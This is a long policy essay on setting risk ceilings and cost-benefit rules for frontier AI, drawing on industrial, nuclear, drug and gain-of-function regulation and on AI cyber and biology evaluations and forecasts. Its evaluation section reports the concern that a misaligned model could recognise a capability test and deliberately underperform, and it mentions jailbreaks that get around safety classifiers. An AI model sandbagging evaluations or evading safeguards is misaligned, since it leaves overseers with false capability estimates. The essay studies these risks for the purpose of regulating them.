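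The economist Martin Weitzman gave a mathematical reason for precaution in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that comparing expected values can break down when extreme losses are not improbable enough. In an invented example, a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion loss adds $10 million to the expected harm. There are also chances of losing $10 billion, $100 billion and so on, with each probability smaller than the last by a fixed factor.

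| Each tenfold larger loss is | Expected harm, counting losses up to $10 trillion | Expected harm, counting losses up to $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times less likely | $19.4 million | $19.7 million |
| 10 times less likely | $50 million | $60 million |
| 5 times less likely | $310 million | $630 million |

Officials can ignore the largest losses in the first row, but in the last row the largest loss makes up about half of the total, so the answer depends mainly on the size of loss at which they stop counting.

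Weitzman's theorem adds risk aversion by assuming that when consumption is *C*, an extra unit is worth *C*^(−*η*), which grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If *Y* is the logarithm of future consumption, the value people place on securing an extra unit in the future depends on the expectation of *e*^(−*ηY*). When *Y* has a normal distribution with known mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the expectation is finite and equals *e*^(−*ημ* + *η*²*σ*²/2). But people must estimate the variance from limited data. Under standard assumptions, their forecast then follows a Student-t distribution, which gives more probability to extreme outcomes, and the expectation is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people would give up almost everything today to secure a little consumption in the worst case.

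William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result needs special assumptions about both the probabilities and the value of consumption near zero. Robert Pindyck showed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that the expected loss is finite if the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit. A distribution with less probability in the extremes can then justify as much spending as one with more. Restriction may also have a small chance of an extreme loss, for instance if the restricted model would have helped to stop a natural pandemic, and infinite expected losses on both sides would give officials no guidance.

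Weitzman did not recommend unlimited spending. He accepted that a bound on the worst loss makes the amount worth spending finite, but pointed out that this amount then depends heavily on the bound, for which there is hardly any evidence. Even without accepting his theorem, officials can publish the largest loss they counted and check whether a larger one would change the decision. A ceiling limits only the probability of a loss above a stated size, so officials don't have to add up the losses, but that probability is also hard to estimate when data are scarce.

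### The consent of those exposed

Unlike workers who accept a dangerous job, who have some say in the risk and are paid a wage for it, people who might catch an engineered virus have not agreed to the risk and can't opt out. If imposing a serious risk on people without their agreement wrongs them, and neither the developer nor its customers can agree on their behalf, then someone with authority to represent them has to decide. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue on similar grounds in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that companies must not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough.

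If everyone exposed had a veto, however, nobody could drive a car or run a chemical plant. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested a weaker requirement in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Political institutions can judge whether a risk meets this requirement. HSE based its criterion for major accidents on the industrial site at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to local people, and ministers judged the danger just tolerable after improvements.

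This is indirect consent at best, and it works less well for frontier models. Canvey Island's residents could vote for the parliament that discussed their risk, but most people who would be exposed to a pandemic started with the help of an American model cannot vote in the United States.

### How established regulators combine them

HSE divides risks into three regions. It treats risks in the top region as unacceptable whatever the benefits, with rare exceptions. In the middle region, people tolerate the risk for the benefits, and whoever creates it must keep reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable. In the bottom region, HSE usually requires no further action. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead compares the risk from reactors with risks people already face.

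| What the figure describes | Level |
|---|---|
| HSE: highest tolerable risk of death for a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| HSE: highest tolerable risk of death for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| HSE: broadly acceptable risk of death for anyone | 1 in a million a year |
| HSE: highest tolerable frequency of an accident that kills 50 or more people, at one major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 a year |
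| NRC: goal for prompt deaths from reactor accidents, for people near a plant | 0.1 percent of their risk from other accidents |
| NRC: goal for cancer deaths from a plant's operation, for people near it | 0.1 percent of their risk from other causes of cancer |

HSE's limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers because the public has the risk imposed on it "in the wider interest of society", so the difference partly reflects consent. Between its upper and lower limits, HSE weighs costs against benefits in a way that favours safety. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* explains that a safety measure is not worth taking if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". HSE has no formula for this factor, but its rules of thumb, which go back to a 1987 inquiry into a nuclear power station, are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public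 and 10 for high ones. A measure that costs $5 million and prevents $1 million of harm would be unnecessary if the risk to the public were low but required if it were high.

According to HSE, the upper limits "rarely bite" because most industries keep risks well below them and because public concern usually determines whether a risk is unacceptable. In 1999/2000, even construction workers had a yearly risk of death of 1 in 21,438. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, the government licensed adventure activities even though the historical death rate was low.

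The duty to reduce risk therefore matters most, but it is hard to apply. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* reports complaints from the nuclear industry that it can be hard to show that a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which can add cost and delay. HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors in 2025 but did not intend to change the principles.

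NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the American goals to a 1980 proposal by the agency's advisory committee, which combined ceilings on risk with a comparison to coal. The committee proposed an upper limit and a lower goal for each risk, plus a cost test under which operators would spend up to $1 million to avert a delayed cancer death and $5 million to avert an early one. It also gave extra weight to accidents with many early deaths, using a coefficient of 1.2. Applied as an exponent, this makes one accident with 1,000 early deaths count as about 4,000 deaths. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant, the likely alternative to a reactor, kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and it proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for a nuclear plant producing the same electricity.

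Risk limits from other industries do not give an obvious ceiling for AI. HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for each member of the public would permit an expected 34,000 deaths a year if a model exposed all 340 million Americans. Its criterion for major accidents is much stricter. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills a million people may happen no more than once in 100 million years. The NRC goal, 0.1 percent of the risk from other accidents, falls in between. If those accidents kill about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, the goal allows 170 expected deaths a year across the whole population, equivalent to a chance of about 1 in 6,000 a year of a pandemic that kills a million. HSE designed its accident criterion for industrial sites and cautions that it may not suit very different risks. Even so, officials can't simply copy one respected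 regulator's figure when the NRC goal and HSE's accident criterion lead to limits that differ by a factor of about 17,000.

HSE's criterion shows what a usable ceiling looks like, since it specifies both the number of deaths and how often they may occur, whereas the bill drafted by Anthropic gives no figure for the likelihood. But a ceiling on deaths alone would be too narrow. The 2011 Fukushima accident displaced many people and caused huge economic losses even though radiation killed very few, and a cyberattack on the power grid could also do great damage while killing few people.

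HSE also treats new activities more strictly than existing ones. It advises planning authorities to refuse most new housing near a chemical plant if the individual risk exceeds 10 in a million a year. That threshold is far below its limit for the public because refusing permission costs much less than making existing homes safe. For the same reason, a government could set a lower trigger for delaying a new model than for withdrawing one that people already depend on.

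Drug regulators have no fixed ceiling on the risk of death. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for patients with a particular condition, given the other treatments available. It approved natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, in November 2004. The manufacturers suspended sales three months later after reports of a rare and often fatal brain infection. Some patients told an FDA committee in 2006 that they would accept the risk, and that June the FDA allowed the drug back for registered patients and clinics only. This case resembles staged access, except that natalizumab patients chose to take the risk for their own benefit, and the victims of a biological attack would have no such choice.

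### American policy on making pathogens more dangerous

The closest parallel to restrictions on frontier models is American policy on research that makes pathogens more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. In 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin modified H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters expected such experiments to improve vaccines and help health agencies recognise dangerous strains early. Critics feared that an escaped virus would start a pandemic.

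On 17 October 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It acted after a series of accidents at federal laboratories and before anyone had completed an official comparison of risks and benefits. The pause affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later exempted 10 of them.

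Published estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than three million, which is larger than any plausible disagreement about the benefits. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby calculated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory might have a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic. Fouchier replied in the same journal that, with his laboratory's precautions, he expected this less than once in 33 billion years.

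The government commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for a full assessment. Its *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016) mainly compared modified viruses with natural ones, because there was too little data on human error in laboratories to calculate absolute probabilities. These comparisons were enough to sort experiments by how much risk they added. The government's biosecurity advisers used the analysis to conclude that only a small subset of experiments needed extra oversight, and that some studies should not go ahead because their potential benefits did not justify the risks.

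In December 2017, the government lifted the pause and adopted a review framework for funding research on enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. Reviewers had to find that the potential benefits to society justified the risks, that no equally effective, safer method existed, that the laboratory could do the work safely, and that the work was ethically justifiable. The framework gave no figure for an acceptable risk or for how large a benefit would justify it. In January 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the framework also didn't explain when a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated", which was the condition for a review. By then, the health department had reviewed only three projects.

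A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the White House had written a replacement policy, and to end funding for such work in countries of concern such as China. The order cited no new assessment of risks and benefits.

Eleven years of comparing risks and benefits settled which experiments deserved scrutiny, but not how likely an accident was or how much risk a given benefit could justify. Two presidents stopped the research without waiting for those answers. Officials who compare the risks and benefits of AI models may be left with similar questions. Evaluations can show which models add the most danger, while the probability of an attack remains in dispute. The requirement to look for a safer method would be easier to apply. Before approving a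 dangerous model for medical research, officials could ask whether an older model would produce the same results.

### The case for intolerable-risk thresholds

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, make the most detailed case for ceilings on AI risk. They want thresholds that prevent devastating harms from ever happening. Because data are scarce, they prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. They call intolerable risks "absolute", meaning that no benefit justifies failing to make every reasonable effort to avoid them. Below that level, they want regulators to give guidance on weighing substantial risks against substantial benefits, which makes their position closer to HSE's than the word "absolute" suggests.

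They recommend that officials leave a margin of safety by setting the threshold at a "substantial" increase in risk, well before a "severe" one. For open-weight models, the threshold would be lower, perhaps halfway to the ability of a human expert. Officials would set some thresholds without counting the model's safeguards, since users can often get around or remove them. A merely detectable improvement, such as a 10 percent gain in accuracy alone, would not count as intolerable but would prompt further tests.

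A test could also fail to show that a model is safe. Suppose the threshold is a 30 percent increase in volunteers' success at a dangerous task, and a study finds an increase of 15 percent, with a confidence interval from 0 to 40 percent. When the average is below the threshold but the interval extends above it, Raman and colleagues recommend a larger study. This is a sensible way to handle a ceiling, because the wide interval leads to more testing instead of an immediate ban.

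A model crosses their threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it is substantially more useful for malicious work than scientific literature, technical manuals and internet archives. They exclude other AI models from this baseline because risk could otherwise grow with every release. Although the threshold is measured against a baseline, it is still a ceiling because officials don't compare the result with the benefits.

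The threshold also leaves out the probability of an attack. Raman and colleagues concede that giving a novice knowledge of such weapons may be tolerable if the novice has almost no chance of obtaining the materials. They set the threshold conservatively anyway because reliable estimates are missing. Some models will therefore cross it without posing an intolerable risk, and these false alarms sacrifice more benefit when the model is more useful. They reduce this problem by saying that some thresholds should only lead to stronger risk management, rather than halt development or release. A government that follows this approach would have to decide in advance what response each threshold triggers.

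They argue that developers should not set the thresholds alone. In a survey they cite, 51 to 78 percent of experts agreed that third parties should set them, and almost 97 percent thought it technically feasible to halt development or release immediately after a breach. A halt was also feasible in the pathogen case, because the government could stop paying, but people disagreed about when one was justified.

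### Can a new technology have a numerical limit?

At a discussion during the AI Action Summit, experts from AI companies, government bodies and the nuclear and aviation industries raised doubts about numerical limits on risk, according to the OECD's account. They said that there is little data on past incidents because frontier models are new and constantly changing, and that the models' many uses make the risks difficult to estimate. They also found it hard to translate a limit on risk into a limit on capability. Some warned against holding every kind of risk to the same standard, since cybercrime is an established problem while loss of control over AI is a newer concern.

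Other participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The NRC's history partly supports them. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a numerical criterion in 1967, and American regulatory staff suggested a limit of one serious accident per million reactor-years in 1973, both before there was a method for quantifying the safety of the usual type of reactor, which came in October 1975. The advisory committee recommended numerical goals in May 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, but accepted that decisions would often still rest mainly on engineering judgement.

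However, regulators did not use these early numbers to decide which reactors could operate. They relied on distance from populated areas, several layers of protection, and pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents. The NRC adopted its safety goals only in 1986, and it notes that the policy statement containing them was not a regulation, although it influenced how the agency analysed new requirements. Even the committee that proposed numerical goals thought sabotage was one of the factors that made very low accident frequencies hard to demonstrate, and deliberate attack is the main risk in AI misuse.

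Nuclear history therefore supports choosing a provisional ceiling on risk before good data exist, so that evaluators know what to measure. It does not show that officials can calculate from the start whether a particular model exceeds that ceiling. Until they can, they would need conservative capability thresholds, as early nuclear regulators needed conservative designs.

The OECD account adds that numbers can hide value judgements. No experiment could show that a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 is better than one of 1 in 100,000, even though such figures look scientific. Ziosi and colleagues report proposals to involve the public in setting these criteria, for instance through panels with members from different groups. This would also bring the decision closer to having the public's consent.

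### A ceiling with a comparison below it

A combined rule for frontier models could have two parts:

1. Officials set a ceiling on the yearly probability that frontier models, taken together, cause a catastrophe of a stated size. They refuse any release that would push the probability above the ceiling, or raise it further if it is already above, until safeguards solve the problem. They count only risk that a restriction would really avert.
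2. Below the ceiling, they compare the harm each possible action would avert with its costs, including the lost benefit. As the total approaches the ceiling, they multiply the harm averted by a growing disproportion factor.

The ceiling applies to total risk because a separate limit for each model would let many small increments add up. In the examples below, the ceiling is 10 in 100,000 a year, existing models contribute 5 in 100,000 unless stated otherwise, and a catastrophe costs $10 trillion.

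| Decision | Marginal rule alone | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ban a model that adds 2 in 100,000 and brings $100 million a year? | Yes | Yes |
| Ban a model that adds 2 in 100,000 and brings $12 billion? | No | No |
| Ban a model that adds 100 in 100,000 and brings $12 billion? | No | Yes, until safeguards cut the addition to 5 |
| Ban a model that adds 2 in 100,000 and brings $12 billion, when existing models contribute 9? | No | Yes, until safeguards cut the addition to 1 |
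| Require a safeguard that averts $160 million of expected harm and costs $400 million, with a disproportion factor of 3? | No | Yes |

A fixed ceiling and the marginal rule lead to different decisions on a ban only for valuable models. A ceiling of 10 in 100,000 on the probability of catastrophe corresponds to $1 billion of expected harm a year. If existing models contributed nothing to that risk, the marginal rule would ban any model worth less than $1 billion a year before it reached the ceiling. The ceiling matters when a model is so useful that the marginal rule would accept a high chance of catastrophe. Under the ceiling, the developer of such a model can still release it by reducing the risk enough, but not merely by showing that the model is even more useful.

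The ceiling, like any cumulative cap, favours developers who release early, as the fourth row shows. Officials could instead require all developers to reduce their contributions to the risk, as long as the earlier models are closed and the government can regulate them.

The rule also gives officials a reason to approve some models when the total risk is already too high. If existing open-weight models have raised that risk to 12 in 100,000 and a new model would help defenders bring it down to 11, both rules favour release. A rule that banned every model while the total risk exceeded the ceiling would keep it at 12.

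## Can evaluations show that the threshold has been crossed?

Officials need to estimate a model's risk, whether they weigh that risk against the benefit or compare it with a maximum acceptable level, but an evaluation gives them only a score. To estimate risk from the score, they have to assume that the test measured the ability, that the ability carries over to real conditions, that somebody would use it to do harm, and that safeguards would not prevent that harm.

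Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators are 90 percent sure a model can plan a certain attack. Suppose also that a plan that works in the test has a 30 percent chance of working against a real target, that somebody has a 10 percent chance of trying each year, and that safeguards miss 20 percent of those who try. The yearly risk is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.5 percent. If each of the last three figures could be three times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from 0.02 to 15 percent. Further tests of the model's ability would refine only the first figure, which is already the most reliable of the four.

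### Does the test measure the ability?

When a model completes a dangerous task, evaluators know it can do at least that much, but they learn much less when it fails, because they may not have found the right way to use it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from cybersecurity. In the first results from the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the flaws of one common type. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions around it, and it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. An official with a threshold of 50 percent would have cleared the model on the first result and restricted it on the second.

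The AI Security Institute had the same difficulty with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It limited each attempt on its simulated networks to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The model was still making progress at that limit, so an attacker who paid for more computation could expect to get further. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The institute cautioned that this did not prove the model was bad at such attacks, because the model got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the simulation. A month later, a newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

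Ten attempts are also very few. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time has a 6 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent.

Barnett and Thiergart worry that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could recognise a test of its hacking ability and deliberately underperform. Evaluators may be able to counter this by training the model on the task, which should bring out an ability it already has. But this training requires correct examples, and evaluators have none for a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

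For these reasons, Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do. A regulator worried about misuse can settle for the narrower claim that the attackers it has in mind could not elicit a dangerous capability from the model. Evaluators can support this claim if they are more skilled than those attackers and have advantages such as access to a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state's intelligence service, and that the tests of 2024 were very likely to miss some capabilities. If the weights leak or the developer publishes them, evaluators lose most of their advantage.

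### From a simulated network to a defended one

The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. In April, Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in May.

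With ten attempts each, the newer version would come out at least this far ahead by luck about 18 percent of the time, even if the two were equally good. But a small real improvement can double the completion rate of a long attack. If every step had to succeed and all were equally hard, a model would need to succeed at 96.3 percent of steps to finish 3 times in 10, and at 98.4 percent to finish 6 times in 10. At 90 percent, it would finish only about 3 times in 100. Officials who count only completed attacks may therefore see almost no sign of progress until shortly before a model succeeds regularly, so the average number of steps completed is a better early warning.

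The simulation had no active defenders, gave the model network access from the start, and did not penalise it for setting off security alerts. If defenders had the same chance of catching the model at each of the 32 steps, a 30 percent success rate would drop to 22 percent with a 1 percent chance per step, 6 percent with a 5 percent chance, and 1 percent with a 10 percent chance. The institute could not tell from its results which of these figures is closest. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. To find out, it planned new simulations with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

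Even a 1 percent success rate is a concern if attempts take little money or effort. An attacker who tries 100 networks, each with an independent 1 percent chance of success, has a 63 percent chance of breaking into at least one. The April result is therefore fairly good evidence about the threat from a ransomware gang that will attack any victim, such as a small clinic with old software, but weak evidence about an attack on a particular bank. Officials could use it to justify safeguards against ransomware, but not to claim that the model can take down a major bank.

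### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Evaluators can't ethically test a whole biological attack, so most set written questions or ask volunteers to plan laboratory work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of this research, found that it was at an early stage and often speculative or limited in its methods. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stronger test, a randomised trial in a physical laboratory.

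The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) switched off. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Together, these tasks simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence.

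Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate with AI ranges from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, and calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A study would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from the observed 6.6 percent to 13.2 percent.

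In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, which also included handling small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.42 times as likely (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). Officials can't multiply this figure across tasks to estimate the effect on a sequence of them. Doing so for three tasks would give 2.9, but the researchers estimated only 1.3 for the whole core sequence (95 percent interval 0.69 to 2.35).

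Signs that AI helped were clearer in the intermediate steps. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. By the end, 69 percent of them had grown cells, compared with 55 percent of those without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. AI helped less with assembling DNA, because the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

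The same models did very well on written biology tests. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write those questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may miss wrong answers. In a computer-based study by Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, the best model on its own often outperformed non-experts using models. A model's test score can therefore overstate what a novice would achieve with it.

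### What the trial can tell a regulator about later models

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to later models. Participants could use GPT-5 only from 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days of the trial. Hong and colleagues point out that newer, specialised systems make far fewer errors in analysing sequences, the kind of error that held participants back when they assembled DNA. They also expect novices to get better at using AI, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. For example, four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to the models.

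The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials in secret. The researchers also simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to combine them into a complete project. But an attacker could spend more than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help, and the trial's rules allowed none of these.

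A regulator can still use three things from the trial. First, the success rate without AI was 6.6 percent, which gives later trials a baseline. Second, the trial provides evidence that written tests overstated how much AI helped novices in mid-2025, which is a reason to demand laboratory evidence before imposing the most burdensome restrictions. Third, it identified where novices get stuck. Evaluators can check within days whether a new model gives correct DNA sequences where older models failed, and if it does, officials should no longer be reassured by the 2025 result.

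Officials could not repeat the whole trial in time for most decisions. It took eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after it ended. If a developer gives the government a model 30 days before release, such a trial will be about half over when the model comes out. Officials could instead test each new generation of models after release and estimate the effect of the next one from the trend. Barnett and Thiergart warn that such forecasts are unreliable, because a dangerous ability may appear at the same time as the milder abilities that were supposed to give warning of it.

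### Would anyone use it?

Tests can't show how many people want to do harm. This matters a great deal for biological weapons, because attacks have been very rare, but hardly at all for cybercrime, because gangs already make money from attacks. Ziosi and colleagues describe the frameworks for anticipating misuse of frontier models as immature and report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

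Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, worked through one scenario in numbers. In it, an individual or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti supposes that AI enables an additional 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan a workable attack. His central estimates are:

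1. The number of people who could engineer such a virus rises from about 89,000 to 981,000.
2. Hardly any of them would try. The figures imply about one attempt every 130 years without AI and one every 20 years with it.
3. One attempt in five starts an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to about 1 percent.
4. Such an epidemic could kill about 2.5 million people.

Righetti reports a rise from 2,000 to 14,000 expected deaths a year. He values the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or about $8.3 million each. Multiplying his central figures gives about 22,500 additional deaths. The two figures presumably differ because he ran a simulation over wide ranges and reported the median result. An official who wants the expected harm needs the mean, which a few very bad outcomes can pull far above the median. Choosing one over the other can change the answer by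 a factor of two.

The ranges are very wide. Righetti's 90 percent interval for the yearly chance with AI runs from 0.15 to about 13 percent. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) reviewed his work. Their middle estimate was 0.6 percent with AI and 0.1 percent without. They had his report in front of them, so their estimates support his less than similar figures reached independently would.

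Righetti's condition is useful because a trial can test it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, and a standard 95 percent interval for the change extends up to about +7 points. So mid-2025 models fell short of a 10-point rise on those tasks, although the trial could not exclude a doubling of the success rate. When few people succeed, a threshold in percentage points is much easier to test than one expressed as a ratio.

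### How much of the added risk do safeguards remove?

A 2025 survey estimated the risk both with and without safeguards. TIME reported that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, questioned 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. It asked them how likely humans were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how AI would change that likelihood.

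In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work. The estimate was 1.25 percent for a separate scenario in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell to 0.4 percent in that scenario if developers kept their models' weights closed and protected the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and the law required companies that make DNA to order to screen customers and orders.

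The table converts these forecasts into expected deaths and money, using Righetti's value of about $8.3 million per death. The survey counts only epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, so the third column is a minimum. The fourth column assumes a million deaths per epidemic.

| Scenario | Chance in a year | Expected deaths at 100,000 per epidemic | Expected deaths at 1 million per epidemic | Loss added to the baseline |
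|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 | 3,000 | none |
| AI matches the best virologists on the test | 1.5% | 1,500 | 15,000 | $10 billion to $100 billion |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 1,250 | 12,500 | $8 billion to $79 billion |
| The same, with safeguards and screening | 0.4% | 400 | 4,000 | $0.8 billion to $8 billion |

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the measures remove 0.85 of those points, or 89 percent of the increase. Officials should not compare the 0.4 percent with the 1.5 percent, because they come from different scenarios.

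The 89 percent is the combined effect of the developers' safeguards and DNA screening, and the institute's summary gives no figure for the safeguards alone. If the two measures worked equally well and independently, each would remove about 68 percent, but nothing in the forecasts supports that assumption. In July 2025, TIME noted that companies were not legally required to screen the sequences they receive. An official who credits a developer's safeguards with the full 89 percent would therefore be relying on a screening law that did not exist when the forecasters answered. An open-weight model would not have even the developer's part of the reduction.

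Evidence from real safeguards supports some reduction but doesn't quantify it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers that scan users' questions and the model's answers, and block information useful for biological weapons. The company also monitors conversations afterwards, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and aims to fix reported weaknesses within days to weeks. These outsiders and other testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic says it could fix. Users can find new ones after release, like the jailbreak reported in June 2026. A single jailbreak helps an attacker less if the attack needs months of advice and the company fixes the jailbreak within a week.

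If the forecasts are roughly right and both safeguards and screening are in place, banning the model would avert at most the remaining 0.1 percentage points of risk, or 100 to 1,000 expected deaths a year. Without those measures, a ban could avert nearly ten times as much. The case for a ban therefore depends heavily on whether the measures are feasible and in place.

### How far to trust the forecasts

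The forecasters were badly wrong on the one prediction that anyone could check quickly. Most expected AI to match the top team on the virology test only after 2030, but by April 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, had found that OpenAI's o3 already did. Given that result, the experts' answers, taken literally, implied a yearly risk of 1.5 percent.

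A later group gave a lower estimate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the trial by Hong and colleagues. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was 0.3 percent, even though models had already matched the virologists and the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Perhaps they considered the test less important than the earlier group had, or perhaps people are poor at predicting how new evidence will change their minds. Either way, officials should be cautious about acting on the 1.5 percent figure merely because a model has passed the test.

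This group overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. Their median forecast was that 27 percent of trial participants with AI and 12 percent without it would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5 and 7 percent. Virologists, who know the work best, overestimated most, forecasting 40 percent with AI and 30 percent without it. After 65 of the 77 forecasters had seen the results, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

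Forecasters underestimated how quickly models would pass a written test and overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory. These errors don't reliably cancel out, because progress on written tests may not lead to more help for novices later.

Individual estimates also varied widely around the middle estimate. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the respondents put the yearly risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, those two risks amount to 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. There are too few such events to check which group is right.

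The forecasts may be more useful for seeing how the risk changes with the evidence. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5 percent of those without it. Their median risk estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. A regulator who assumed that risk rises in proportion to uplift would have expected this fivefold increase in novices' success to raise it to 1.5 percent. The respondents apparently expected intent, materials and other obstacles to keep preventing most attacks.

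Some decisions remain sound despite this uncertainty. At the low end of the table, safeguards and screening avert about $7 billion of expected harm a year in the influenza scenario. If the forecasts were 20 times too high, these measures would still avert about $350 million a year, enough to justify them even if they were fairly expensive. But a permanent ban on a model worth several billion dollars a year would no longer be worthwhile if the forecasts were that far off.

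### Who should have to prove what?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger protections, which was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed the stronger protections, so it released the model with them and continued testing. It reserved the right to remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

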